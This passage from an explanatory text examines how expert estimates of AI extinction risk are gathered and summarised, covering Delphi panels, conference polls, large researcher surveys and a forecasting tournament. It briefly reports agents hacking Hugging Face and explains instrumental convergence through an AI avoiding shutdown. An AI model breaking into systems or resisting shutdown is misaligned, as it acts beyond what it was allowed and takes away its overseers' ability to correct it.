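The best-known procedure of this kind is the Delphi method, developed in the early Cold War by researchers at the RAND Corporation, an American think tank with close ties to the military. In an experiment that Norman Dalkey and Olaf Helmer described in 1963, seven experts estimated how many atomic bombs an enemy would need to cut American munitions output by a set amount. The organisers questioned the experts separately over five rounds and passed on facts and considerations that some of them had raised, without saying whose they were. The first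 estimates ranged from 50 to 5,000 bombs, and the later ones were much closer together.

In a typical Delphi study today, the organiser reports the median and the range of the middle half of the answers after each round. People whose answers fall outside that range write down their reasons, and the organiser circulates them unsigned before everyone answers again. An anonymous expert therefore still has to defend an unusual number, which a simple show of cards doesn't require.

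Gene Rowe and George Wright reviewed experiments on Delphi in 1999. Delphi groups were more accurate than a plain average of separate answers in twelve studies, less accurate in two and tied in two. Compared with ordinary face-to-face groups, they were more accurate in five studies, less accurate in one and tied in two. The experiments used questions whose answers the experimenters could look up or wait for, and the participants were often students. The results give some reason to prefer Delphi to an open argument about extinction, but they can't show how accurate the resulting estimate is.

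Convergence can also mislead, because people who see a median tend to move towards it even without a good reason. A Delphi study can therefore reproduce, more slowly, the herding that Lorenz found in Zurich. Publishing the first-round forecasts next to the final ones lets readers see how much of the agreement existed before the feedback.

A sealed-envelope panel is roughly a two-round Delphi study with a live conversation between the rounds. The conversation is quicker than circulating written reasons, and it lets panelists ask follow-up questions, but it again favors the most senior or most fluent panelists.

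### What AI panels have put on record

There are few published records of AI researchers making anonymous written forecasts at panels and meetings. Accounts of the best-known events include plenty of argument about the danger, but none includes a full set of sealed extinction estimates, along with the question asked and who was on the panel.

The DealBook Summit, an annual business conference in New York, has twice put a suitable group on stage. *The A.I. Revolution* (The New York Times, 2024) presents a session from December 2024 in which the columnist Kevin Roose looked for common ground among leading figures in AI. It lists the ten participants without any probabilities. They included Jack Clark of Anthropic, Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, and Ajeya Cotra, who worked on risks from advanced AI at the funder Open Philanthropy. The others were Peter Lee of Microsoft Research,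 Josh Woodward of Google Labs, the roboticist Marc Raibert, the chatbot founder Eugenia Kuyda, the investors Sarah Guo and Rana el Kaliouby, and the law professor Tim Wu.

If those ten had written their forecasts on sealed cards, the median would have depended heavily on who was invited. Two of the ten worked mainly on catastrophic risk. The median of ten answers, placed in order, is halfway between the fifth and the sixth, and those answers would probably have come from people who think about extinction only occasionally.

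The panel on AGI in November 2026 was smaller. Michael Barbaro of the podcast The Daily questioned Hendrycks, Max Hodak of the brain-implant company Science Corporation, Lila Ibrahim of Google DeepMind, Mati Staniszewski of the voice company ElevenLabs and Clem Delangue of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. *Dan Hendrycks calls for a pause on frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Hendrycks wanted an indefinite pause on the largest training runs, and that Hodak replied that enforcing one would take "an exhaustive surveillance state". We can't infer much about their probabilities from this exchange, because Hodak could agree with Hendrycks about the risk and still think a pause would be worse. Sealed written forecasts from both men would have shown whether they disagreed about the risk itself or only about how to respond to it.

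Delangue arrived with 18 minutes left and might have heard part of the debate by then. In a sealed round, an organiser would have had to report his forecast card separately or leave it out.

The Curve is a yearly, invitation-only conference in Berkeley whose organiser chooses the mix of lab staff, officials, academics and journalists, according to the Golden Gate Institute's *The Curve*. Much of the October 2026 meeting took place under the Chatham House Rule, which lets participants repeat what they heard but not reveal who said it. Pariser (2026), in *What I saw around the Curve, 2026*, could therefore report that the leader of one AI lab had become substantially more worried about losing control after an incident in which OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face. He also describes dread "bordering on panic" under the friendly surface.

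The Chatham House Rule is better suited to candid conversation than to collecting estimates. It keeps speakers' identities from the public but not from the other participants. The lab leader's rivals, funders and perhaps employees may have been in the room when he spoke. And since people speak in turn, the rule doesn't prevent earlier estimates from anchoring later ones.

At the previous year's conference, attendees answered questions by sticking pins into boards. One board asked how big a change AI would be, with 8 meaning something like electricity or the internet and 10 something like the rise of the human species. Dozens of people voted, and most chose the top of the scale. One attendee who wrote up the results noted a single vote in the 8s. The person who had set up the board then explained that this was one of three sample pins, placed at 8, 9 and 10 to show people how to answer. Because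 the pins were anonymous, nobody could tell the samples from real answers, and everyone who voted had already seen where the earlier pins stood.

Other meetings have produced figures that can be mistaken for extinction estimates. Taylor (2023) reports that 42% of the chief executives surveyed at the invitation-only Yale CEO Summit believed AI had the potential to destroy humanity. This is the share of executives who held that belief, and one who put the chance at one in a thousand could honestly have agreed. The respondents were also business leaders rather than AI researchers.

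An older poll asked about extinction more directly. In July 2008, researchers at Oxford passed an informal questionnaire around a conference on global catastrophic risks. The median estimates were a 5% chance that superintelligent AI would wipe out humanity by 2100 and a 19% chance of extinction from all causes. Those figures show that people who study catastrophes were worried long before today's chatbots, but the respondents had chosen to attend a conference on the subject and may have been more worried than other researchers.

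### The Harvard poll

The best-documented anonymous poll at a single event took place at Harvard on 11 March 2026. Nate Soares, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that campaigns against building superintelligence, gave a talk based on his book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The physicist Greg Kestin then questioned him for about 35 minutes, raising counterarguments he had gathered beforehand, and the audience asked questions at the end. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports what the audience thought before and after.

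People answered on their phones without giving their names. The main question was how likely it was that future advances in AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Respondents had to assume that AI companies would proceed largely unimpeded by outside intervention. The question had no time horizon. People chose one of seven probability ranges: under 5%, 5–20%, 20–40%, 40–60%, 60–80%, 80–95% and above 95%.

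About 180 people attended, of whom 129 answered a poll before the talk and 113 answered one afterwards. Kestin and Soares could match responses across both polls for 89 people, and their main results cover only those 89 people.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Median answer | 40–60% | 60–80% |
| Mean, using the midpoint of each range | 50.5% | 56.9% |
| Share of people answering 40% or more | 57% | 65% |
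| Mean confidence, on a scale from 1 to 5 | 2.72 | 3.02 |
| Share agreeing that the risk should be a global priority | 93% | 96% |

The "before" column is close to a sealed forecast, since people answered privately and before hearing the speaker. However, they had already seen the title of his book, which was a strong anchor and also influenced who attended. A 2023 survey of AI researchers that used nearly the same question had a median answer of 5%.

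The answer ranges also affected the results. Estimates of one in ten thousand and 4% both counted as 2.5% in the mean. The middle option was "roughly a coin flip", an easy choice for someone who has never thought about the question.

The median rose from one range to the next, although most people did not change their answer. Of the 89, 54 gave the same answer twice, 29 moved up and 6 moved down. The movement was concentrated among newcomers. Of the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject, nine moved up and none moved down, for an average rise of 12 points. The estimates of the 32 who had heard a great deal rose by 3 points on average. Of the ten who called themselves experts, eight gave the same answer and two moved down.

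Kestin and Soares acknowledge that two people are too few to support any theory about experts. The pattern among everyone else could be because a first encounter with an argument moves people more than a fifth does, or because newcomers are quicker to go along with a confident speaker. The poll can't distinguish between these explanations.

Drop-out adds some uncertainty because forty people who answered before the talk could not be matched afterwards. Some may have left because the talk didn't impress them. If all forty had lowered their estimates by 10 points, the average rise across the 129 would have been about 1.3 points instead of 6.4. That is a harsh assumption, but the poll contains no evidence against it.

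Soares also had a stake in the result, as the speaker, the author of the book and a co-author of the study. The study reports the questions, the drop-out and the breakdown by familiarity in full, which reduces this problem. The forecasts came from an audience that had come to hear him, and only ten of its members claimed any expertise.

### The Summit on Existential Security survey

The other well-documented poll surveyed attendees of the Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting that the charity Centre for Effective Altruism runs for leaders of work on existential risk. In February 2026, before that year's meeting, the organisers asked attendees: "What is the probability of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100?" They published the answers of the 59 people who consented.

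The median was 25% and the mean 34%. The middle half of the answers ran from 14% to 50%. More people answered in the twenties than in any other band of ten points, but nine of the 59 gave 70% or more, which is why the mean is so far above the median. The answers ranged from 5% to 95%, even though the organisers had invited the group for its shared concern.

The question doesn't mention AI. One respondent thought full extinction fairly hard to bring about and said that most of their probability came from the indirect effects of new technology, such as a nuclear war after civilisation had collapsed. Another expected competition to produce superintelligence and didn't see how humans could keep control of it. The organisers published no breakdown by cause, so the 25% is only an upper limit on the probability the middle respondent assigned to extinction from AI.

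Respondents also read "disempowerment" in different ways. One put extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment, which might not make the future bad. Another did not count a future as disempowerment if humans' considered preferences still had a major influence on it, even if no present-day humans were around. A third doubted that most people control their own lives even now. These respondents could agree about what will happen and still write down very different numbers. Reporting the result as "experts see a 25% chance of extinction" misstates the outcome they were forecasting.

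Leaving out people who refused publication could also have shifted the median. Suppose another twenty attendees had answered but refused publication. If all twenty had given estimates below 14%, the median of the whole group would lie between 14% and 25%. If all twenty had given estimates above 50%, it would lie between 25% and 50%. The estimates of real refusers would probably be less lopsided.

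The survey drew criticism for whom it left out. One critic objected that the organisers had selected attendees partly for sharing a set of ideas, given them memos by prominent members of the same circle, and then polled them. An organiser accepted that the guest list leaned that way, but replied that attendees' votes soon determined which memos were prominent, and that many people had probably answered before reading any. This is a reasonable answer to the objection about the memos, but the guest list remains the main problem, because people who think extinction is unlikely rarely choose to work on preventing it.

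### Combining several forecasts into one

Organisers usually want a single headline number, which they can get in several ways. Suppose the forecasts on the seven sealed cards are 0.1%, 2%, 5%, 10%, 20%, 50% and 90%.

The median is the fourth card, 10%. The mean is 177.1 ÷ 7, or 25.3%. A third method uses odds, which are the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. A probability of 20% means odds of 0.2 ÷ 0.8, or 0.25, and 90% means odds of 9. The *geometric mean of odds* is the seventh root of the product of all seven odds, or about 0.115. Converted back to a probability, that is 0.115 ÷ 1.115, or 10.3%.

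Removing one person from the panel shows what each method is sensitive to:

| | All seven | Without the 90% card | Without the 0.1% card |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 10% | 7.5% | 15% |
| Mean | 25.3% | 14.5% | 29.5% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 10.3% | 5.3% | 20.3% |

The 90% card accounts for over half of the 177.1 percentage points that the forecasts add up to, and making the lowest forecasts even lower can't offset it. If the person who wrote 0.1% had written 0.001% instead, the mean would still round to 25.3%.

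The geometric mean of odds would drop to 5.6% after that change, because even a hundredfold difference between two tiny numbers affects it substantially. A single answer of 0% makes it zero, whatever the other six people wrote. This sensitivity is a drawback for extinction estimates, because someone who writes 0.001% rather than 0.1% may only be expressing scorn.

There are principled arguments for both. If exactly one of the seven people has the right probability, and a reader has no idea which, the reader's own probability should be the ordinary mean. The geometric mean of odds handles new evidence consistently. If a discovery doubles everyone's odds, the geometric mean also doubles, from 0.115 to 0.23, whether the organiser combines the cards before or after the discovery. The order does matter with the ordinary mean, which is 32.4% if the seven people update first but 40.4% if the organiser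 doubles the odds of the old mean.

Some forecasting researchers go further and push the combined number away from 50%, on the theory that each person knows something the others don't and would give a more extreme estimate if they knew it all. For example, raising the pooled odds to the power of 1.5 would turn 10.3% into 3.8%. The theory applies poorly to AI researchers, who have mostly read the same papers and talked to the same people.

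With seven cards, the organiser does best to publish them all, because the estimates range from one in a thousand to nine in ten. That range is the most informative fact about this panel, and none of the summaries shows it.

### What anonymity costs

The organiser's choice of guests can matter more than what the guests write. If the organiser of the invented panel had replaced the person who wrote 90% with a second person who would write 2%, the median would have fallen from 10% to 5% and the mean from 25.3% to 12.7%. This would happen without anyone changing their mind, even if the procedure were fair to everyone in the room. Readers therefore need to know how the organiser drew up the guest list to interpret the median.

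On a small panel, people may also guess who wrote an anonymous forecast. If the DealBook panelists of November 2026 had handed in anonymous cards and one had read 85%, most of the audience would have suspected Hendrycks, who had given a figure above 80% in 2023 and had just called for a pause. They might have been wrong, which would have been worse for both him and the person who wrote it. Anonymity therefore gives the least protection to people with the most unusual views, and panelists can foresee this. A bigger group helps, as does reporting only ranges, though ranges give less detail.

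Panelists also have little incentive to put effort into an anonymous forecast. No one will score a forecast about 2100 in time for them to care, and they don't risk embarrassment if their names aren't attached, so a panelist can write 10% just because it sounds responsible.

Some readers conclude that anonymous experts deserve little credence, including one who put the word "experts" in quotation marks when commenting on the Summit survey. Their case is fairly strong. Readers can check Christiano's figures against his job and his earlier statements. But they can't tell whether a card with 50% written on it came from someone who has spent a decade on the problem or someone who learned of it last month, and they can't ask that person why the answer isn't 5%.

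Organisers can partly answer the objection by publishing participants' names without linking them to forecasts. Readers can then judge the group's expertise. If organisers also publish unsigned written reasons, as in a Delphi study, readers can judge the arguments too. But a list of names makes it easier to guess who gave which forecast, so this works better for a group of sixty than for a group of seven.

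The rest of the objection depends on what the numbers are used for. An unsigned 50% with no argument attached is very weak evidence about whether AI will kill everyone, but it may be better evidence than a signed one of what a group of people believes. Coxon's claim that insiders soften their views for the press was about those beliefs.

Existing polls can't settle that. The Summit's median of 25% is higher than Hubinger's "above 10%" might suggest, but the Summit asked different people about a broader outcome and a much longer period. A small 2021 survey of people working on AI risk also produced higher numbers than researchers had tended to give under their own names. One commentator suggested that public attribution might favour lower estimates, but said the gap could also be due to chance or to respondents being influenced by knowing that someone from MIRI was asking.

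A fair test would put the same question to the staff of one lab and randomly choose half of them to sign their answers. Suppose answers varied as widely as they did at the Summit, where the standard deviation was 24 points. With twenty people in each half, the two means could easily differ by 15 points through luck alone. With two hundred in each half, luck would rarely account for more than about 5 points, but no panel has four hundred members.

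## Large surveys of AI researchers

An emailed survey can reach thousands of researchers, most of whom will never sit on a panel. The latest to make news came in November 2026. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports that more than half of the AI researchers questioned favour slowing or stopping frontier AI development. Sandle takes this as a sign that unease about the pace of AI development has spread beyond a small group of safety campaigners.

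A large survey in 2023 asked researchers what rate of AI progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's long-term future. About 35% chose a slower rate, a similar share chose a faster one, and 27% chose the current pace, according to The Decoder. About 15% chose a much faster rate, compared with about 5% who chose a much slower one.

The two results may not be comparable, though, because someone can feel most hopeful about a future with slower AI progress and still oppose any attempt to slow it. A headline percentage also doesn't show how many people ignored the survey invitation.

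The older survey series that produced the 2023 figures is still the main source of extinction probabilities from a large number of researchers. A wish to slow down, like a signature on the July 2026 open letter, isn't a probability.

### The Expert Survey on Progress in AI

Katja Grace of AI Impacts, a small research group in Berkeley, has run the Expert Survey on Progress in AI four times, in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. The 2024 results have been slow to appear. In July 2025, AlexChalk (2025) asked a forum for newer surveys in *AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?*, and Grace replied that hers should be out soon. Three months later, AI Impacts' *FAQ* still listed the results as coming soon. In March 2026, the creator of a prediction market copied by Mantic (2024) still planned to use them to settle the market.

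AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) dates the newest extinction figures in the series to October 2023, seven months after the release of GPT-4. Anyone who quotes them as what AI researchers think today is quoting opinions formed before most of the recent progress.

Other groups have since surveyed researchers, mostly about other topics. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes a panel of experts whom the Forecasting Research Institute surveys repeatedly. The panel's median member expects AI to be comparable to a "technology of the century" by 2040. This forecast is about how much AI will matter, and is compatible with either good or bad outcomes.

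The 2022 survey went to researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences, and 738 replied. Three differently worded questions about the chance of extinction or something similarly bad had median answers of 5%, 5% and 10%. The 10% figure became famous, and in March 2023 Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin, co-founders of the nonprofit Center for Humane Technology, told audiences that half of AI researchers saw at least a 10% chance that humans would go extinct from our inability to control AI. Their claim was based on 162 answers to a question that also covered permanent disempowerment, which they left out.

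Grace expanded the pool to six publication venues for the 2023 survey. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports results from 2,778 researchers, more than any earlier survey of the field.

### Three versions of one question

Each version of the extinction question began "What probability do you put on" and used the same wording for the outcome, "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The versions differed in the stated cause and in whether they included a deadline. The labels in the left column are only for convenience.

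| Version | Cause named | Deadline | Answers | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General | "future AI advances" | None | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| Control | "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" | None | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| 100-year | "future AI advances" | "within the next 100 years" | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |

A computer randomly assigned each respondent one of three versions, and about half got the general one, which Kestin and Soares adapted for their Harvard audience. Random assignment means the three groups differ only by chance, so any sizeable difference between their answers should come from the wording.

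The control version produced a higher median and mean than the version about ruin from AI by any route. This is odd, because losing control of AI systems is only one of the ways AI could ruin humanity, so ruin through loss of control can't be more likely than ruin from AI overall. With groups this large, luck alone would rarely produce a three-point gap between the means.

Tversky and Kahneman found the same error in 1983. They asked some people how likely it was that a flood somewhere in North America would drown more than a thousand people within a year, and asked others about a California earthquake that caused such a flood. People gave the earthquake scenario higher estimates, although every such flood would also count towards the broader question. A named cause gives people a story to picture. "Human inability to control" AI is easier to picture than "future AI advances", which may explain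 why the survey's answers were inconsistent.

Adding the deadline "within the next 100 years" left the median at 5% and lowered the mean by less than two points, a difference that could plausibly be due to chance. Perhaps most respondents think that if AI destroys humanity, it will do so within a century. Or they may have answered from a rough level of worry and paid little attention to the dates.

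Every respondent was also asked to assume that somebody will build high-level machine intelligence, meaning machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. They then divided 100% among five long-run outcomes for humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". The median for "extremely bad" was 5% and the mean was 9%. These estimates are conditional on such machines being built, and they can include bad outcomes short of extinction. The format may also have raised them, since people who divide a total among labelled boxes tend to put something in each.

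EA Crux Project's *Expert Opinion* notes that the survey's means run from 9% to 19.4% and suggests that individual experts may not hold stable beliefs. Some of that range is legitimate, because the two figures are answers to different questions. The gap between the control version and the general one is better evidence of unstable beliefs, because the control version is narrower yet drew higher estimates, and no consistent person could give both answers.

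### Why the mean is three times the median

On the general version of the question, the median was 5% and the mean 16.2%. Half of the respondents answered 5% or less, so they contributed at most 2.5 points to the mean. The other half contributed at least 13.7 points, so their answers averaged at least 27%. The mean is higher than the median because no answer can be more than five points below the median, while some people wrote 50% or 90%.

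Grace and colleagues also found that between 38% and 51% of respondents, depending on the question, put at least a 10% chance on outcomes as bad as human extinction. The 51% must come from the control version, because only that version had a median as high as 10%.

Of all respondents, 68% thought that good outcomes from high-level machine intelligence were more likely than bad ones, but 48% of these optimists still gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance. Among the pessimists, 59% gave extremely good outcomes at least a 5% chance. A newspaper could accurately report from this survey either that most AI researchers are optimists or that many of them fear for humanity's survival.

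Short summaries of these surveys can easily leave out details. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), for instance, says that AI researchers estimate a mean 14.4% extinction risk within 100 years. The number is right, but the question also counted disempowerment, and the median answer was 5%.

### Who answered and who didn't

The organisers looked for the email address of everyone who had recently published at the six venues and wrote to about 20,000 people. They sent an announcement in advance and several reminders, and paid about $50 for a completed survey. About 15% of the people they contacted took part.

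That response rate isn't unusually low. AI Impacts cites an analysis of 199 surveys in which the median response rate was 26% and the expected rate for invitation lists of more than 20,000 people was around 10%. A low rate is a problem only if it brings non-response bias. That is a concern on this subject because, as one reader commented on Grace (2024), *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*, many AI researchers don't seem worried about AI and so may not have opened the survey.

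The survey invitation described the topic as "the future of AI progress" and didn't mention risk, so researchers had little reason to stay away because of that subject. People who clicked through could view three pages of questions before they had to answer one, and only the third page mentioned extinction. About 15% of those who viewed the questions left without answering any. Of those who answered at least one, 95% reached the end.

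AI Impacts works out the worst case for how the few who dropped out could have skewed the median. If the missing 5% were the least worried people, the true median would be the 47.5th percentile of the recorded answers. If another 5%, equally unworried, skipped the question, it would be about the 45th percentile. The answer at both percentiles is 5%, the same as the recorded median.

The same arithmetic indicates that people who work on AI safety did not raise the median much. They were probably keener than others to take part, and a handful wrote in to check that their colleagues had received invitations. But only 10.3% of respondents said that the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines had been a particular interest of theirs. Even if all of them gave very high numbers and we removed them all, the new median would again be at about the 45th percentile of the old answers, so it would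 hardly move.

The most persuasive check looks at respondents who said they had given the subject little or very little thought, meaning that it had come up in conversation a few times at most. Concern about extinction is very unlikely to have drawn them to the survey, and their median was also 5%.

Other checks found small distortions in both directions. Women took part at about two-thirds of the overall rate and tended to expect less extreme outcomes, good or bad, but they made up only about a tenth of the people invited. People who had studied as undergraduates in Asia were also less likely to reply, and those who did gave higher probabilities of extinction or disempowerment, so correcting for their lower response rate would raise the result.

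None of this covers the 85% who never replied. Surveyors can look up their age, sex and country, but not their opinions. Researchers who answered despite having barely thought about superintelligence may differ from equally uninterested researchers who deleted the email. An invitation about the future of AI progress will appeal most to people who expect a lot of progress. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* warns that surveys may over-represent researchers who are optimistic about the field's potential. These researchers could easily give higher probabilities of disaster too, because AI would have to be powerful to kill everyone.

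A small difference in response rates could move the median. Almost 58% of respondents gave at least a 5% chance to extremely bad outcomes. Suppose that only half of the 20,000 people invited would have given an estimate that high, and that 16% of them replied, compared with 12% of everyone else. Then about 57% of the replies would have been 5% or higher, close to the actual result. With a slightly larger difference, the true median would be below 5%, perhaps 2% or 3%. AI Impacts calls it "highly implausible" that people motivated by fear of extinction produced the headline figure, and the evidence supports that, but a modest bias from some other source is harder to rule out.

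If 38% of respondents put the chance of an outcome as bad as extinction at 10% or more, that is roughly 1,000 people. Even if all 17,000 researchers who didn't respond had said zero, those 1,000 would still be about one in twenty of the researchers publishing at the field's main venues. Grace's own case for doing the survey relies on little more than the fact that some people who work in AI are worried about extinction. People used to say that none were, which would be a strong reason for the public to relax if it were true.

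### The charge of exaggeration

In January 2024, *Scientific American* published an article headlined "AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks". Critics have made similar complaints about the survey series for years, and AI Impacts answered many of them in October 2025.

Respondents were randomly given one of three versions of the question, and 95% of them answered it. Some readers saw that 655 people had answered the 100-year version and mistakenly concluded that the other two thousand had skipped it, when they had received a different version. The 162 people who answered in 2022 were also randomly selected, so their answers are a fair sample of the 738 people who replied that year, though chance could have shifted the share giving an estimate of 10% or more by about eight percentage points either way.

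Critics also questioned the funding, because some funders of AI Impacts are themselves worried about AI. Grace replies that funding for this work has been easy to find, so she has little reason to please funders, and that much of the money goes on payments meant to reduce non-response bias. She argues that it would be strange to spend $100,000 on removing a bias and then reintroduce it as a favour. The questions and methods are public, so readers can judge for themselves. She also tried sending the 2022 invitation under different names and logos, including that of MIRI, Nate Soares's institute, and saw no consistent effect on who replied, though she acknowledges that this was not a careful experiment.

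Another objection is that someone who thinks extinction is extremely unlikely may still write a small round number, such as 5%, when asked for a percentage. Grace discusses a 2023 study by Ezra Karger and colleagues in which one group first saw examples of rare events, such as a one in 300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and then answered in the form "1 in X". Their estimates of extinction were nearly a million times lower than those of people who answered in the usual way.

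Grace doubts that this explains her results. Someone who thought the chance was one in a million and wanted to enter a whole number would write 0 or 1, not 5. Many people answered 10%, 20% or 50%, and it would be odd if those answers were sincere and the 5% answers were slips. Respondents who had thought a lot about the subject gave similar or somewhat higher numbers, but they should have given lower ones if reflection reduced people's estimates.

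Those are good replies to the idea of a rounding error, but they are less convincing against the possibility that many respondents had no number in mind and took one from the format. The lightning example also anchors people on tiny figures, so it isn't a neutral test. When two reasonable formats give answers a million times apart, at least one group's answers mostly reflect the format, and it isn't obvious which group's.

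The researchers' forecasts about their own field show the same weakness. In 2023, the median date for an even chance of high-level machine intelligence was 2047, thirteen years earlier than in 2022. The median date for an even chance that all occupations could be fully automated was 2116. Machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people could presumably do every job, so respondents gave dates almost seventy years apart for nearly the same event. The median estimates of extinction risk did not change between the two years. The researchers' views on the danger may be stable, or 5% may be what people write when they consider something unlikely but don't want to dismiss it.

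Grace most fully accepts the criticism of the outcome described in the question. She chose a phrase broader than "extinction" to include futures in which a few humans survive but humanity has in effect ended. As a result, nobody knows how much of the 5% respondents assigned to extinction and how much to disempowerment. She suspects the share for literal extinction is low, since some respondents wrote in other disasters and AI researchers seem to worry more about other things. Saying that "AI researchers see a 5% risk of extinction" therefore overstates the median respondent's answer, even if the sample was perfect.

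A survey from University College London gives some support to that suspicion. In summer 2024 its organisers got answers from 4,260 AI researchers (Tech Brew, 2025). They asked an open question, "What worries you most about AI?" Their summary, published by Responsible AI UK, is titled *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI? Our survey suggests not*. The organisers wanted to correct a debate in which, they wrote, most researchers are "drowned out by the loud voices of a few powerful people".

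The question doesn't fully support that conclusion. A researcher who gives extinction a 5% chance may well name disinformation first because it is already happening. Most people asked about their biggest worry wouldn't mention a house fire, though they buy insurance against one. The London survey also had a response rate of only 4%, according to AI Impacts, which was defending a rival survey. The two results are compatible if many researchers see a real chance of catastrophe but seldom think about it.

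### Severin Field's two camps

Neither survey explains why researchers disagree. Severin Field tried to find out in 2025 by asking 111 AI experts which AI safety ideas they knew, which objections they held and how they reacted to the main arguments.

He found that their views fell into two clusters. One camp saw AI as a tool that its users can control. The other saw it as an agent that may come to act on its own and escape control, and thought safety research much more important. Even so, 78% of the whole group agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. Concern isn't limited to the second camp, since someone who sees AI as a tool can still fear what a terrorist would do with it.

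Field also asked when humanity should build AGI. According to *The AI Risk Spectrum*, the options were never; eventually, but not soon; soon, but not as fast as possible; and as fast as possible. Separate options are more informative than a single percentage for "slowing or stopping", which combines people who would never build AGI with people who would like a few more years.

The result that attracted the most interest was that only 21% of the experts had heard of *instrumental convergence*, the idea that AI systems with very different goals will tend to pursue some of the same intermediate ones. For example, being switched off would hinder a system designed to cure cancer as well as one designed to win at chess, so avoiding shutdown would help with either goal. The idea is basic to the case for worrying about AI, and the least worried experts were the least likely to know such concepts.

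People tend to learn the vocabulary of subjects they already take seriously, so unfamiliarity with the argument may not be why some researchers are unworried. Astrologers know more astrological terms than most astronomers do, but that doesn't mean astronomers would believe in horoscopes if they read more about them. Researchers who were already worried had a reason to read about AI safety, and some made a career of it. If 20 of the 111 worked on safety, their answers could create much of the link between knowledge and worry, even if no one else's opinion depended on what they knew.

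The larger survey provides some evidence that ignorance isn't keeping people calm. Respondents who had barely thought about smarter-than-human machines didn't have a lower median than everyone else, and those who had thought about them a lot gave only somewhat higher numbers. People who have thought about the social impact of such machines don't necessarily know the arguments about them, but they often will. The newcomers in the Harvard audience are evidence for the opposite view, but they had just listened to a persuasive advocate for one side, and a good sceptic might have brought their estimates back down.

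Selection therefore looks like the better explanation for most of the link, though the evidence is thin. An experiment could settle the question by randomly assigning researchers who don't know about instrumental convergence to read either a neutral explanation of it, including the best objections, or a text on another topic. If the first group's estimates rose and stayed higher for some months, their earlier low estimates would have been partly due to not knowing the concept.

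Even without that experiment, Field's result affects how much weight the low estimates deserve. A researcher who says we can always switch the machine off, but has never heard the argument that it might try to stop us, has not answered that argument, though he may still be right. It would also be useful to know how many worried researchers could state the strongest objections to their own view.

### Whether published authors are the right experts

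Survey organisers can name the group their sample comes from, which panel organisers usually can't. For example, anyone can check who published at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, in a given year. Readers can then work out how wrong the result might be under different assumptions about the people who didn't reply. Organisers can also give different people different wordings, which is how we know that the wording about control draws higher answers.

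The choice of group matters as much in a survey as it does in a panel. Published researchers gave a median of 5%, compared with 25% at the Summit on Existential Security, and the difference in the questions probably explains only part of that gap. In 2023 the medians for researchers in industry and in universities, and for people who had studied in America, Europe and Asia, were all at least 5%, which makes it less likely that one enthusiastic group within the field produced the figure.

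Publishing a paper is a fairly low bar, however, so the list of authors includes students in their first year of research and people who work on narrow problems such as detecting tumours in scans. It leaves out engineers at frontier labs who build the strongest models and don't publish. If Coxon is right that those engineers are more frightened than they appear, a survey of published authors will miss many of them.

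Researchers can also choose experts by reputation. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports interviews held in August and September 2025 with 25 leading researchers. Twenty of them named the automation of AI research among the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Interviewers can ask people what they mean by "severe", which isn't possible with a form sent to 20,000 people. But the results depend on which researchers the interviewers consider leading.

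None of these groups is expert in everything the question involves. Someone who trains large models may know roughly how capable they will be in two years and whether they do what their makers intend. But whether such a system could kill eight billion people depends on biology, weapons and how governments behave in a crisis, and a machine-learning researcher may know no more about these than any other well-informed person.

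## Forecasting tournaments and structured disagreement

A forecasting tournament can bring AI researchers and specialists in wars or epidemics into the same discussion for months. Participants compete for prizes, and they explain their estimates in writing, read each other's explanations, argue and revise. A survey respondent can answer 5% without explaining or reconsidering it.

Forecasters' reasons may be more useful than their numbers. Two forecasters can both put the risk of extinction at 1%, one because she doubts that AGI will arrive this century and the other because he doubts that it would kill everyone. A breakthrough at a lab should raise her estimate but not his.

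### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The best-known tournament on human extinction ran from June to October 2022 and ended a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The Forecasting Research Institute, which Philip Tetlock co-founded, organised the tournament and recruited 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. Thirty-two of the experts specialised in AI, and the others in biological, nuclear, climate or general long-run risks.

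Participants first made their forecasts alone. They then worked in teams of only superforecasters or only experts, and after that in mixed teams. In the last stage, they read another team's arguments and made their final forecasts. Each team wrote a summary of its members' arguments, and the organisers gave prizes for good written explanations of forecasts.

In 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, a podcast interview, the tournament's lead author explains that he and his colleagues asked separately about extinction and about catastrophe. A catastrophe meant the death of at least 10% of the world's population within five years. A fall to fewer than 5,000 people counted as extinction. Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, gives these median forecasts:

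| AI causes | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction | Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| Extinction | AI specialists | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |
| Catastrophe | Superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| Catastrophe | AI specialists | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |

The specialists' median for extinction by 2100 is about eight times the superforecasters'. Most of that gap comes from disagreement about how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe. Dividing each group's extinction figure by its catastrophe figure gives 18% for the superforecasters and 25% for the specialists, so the groups had fairly similar views of how often such a catastrophe would lead to extinction. The calculation is rough because the person who gave the median answer on extinction may not have given the median answer on catastrophe.

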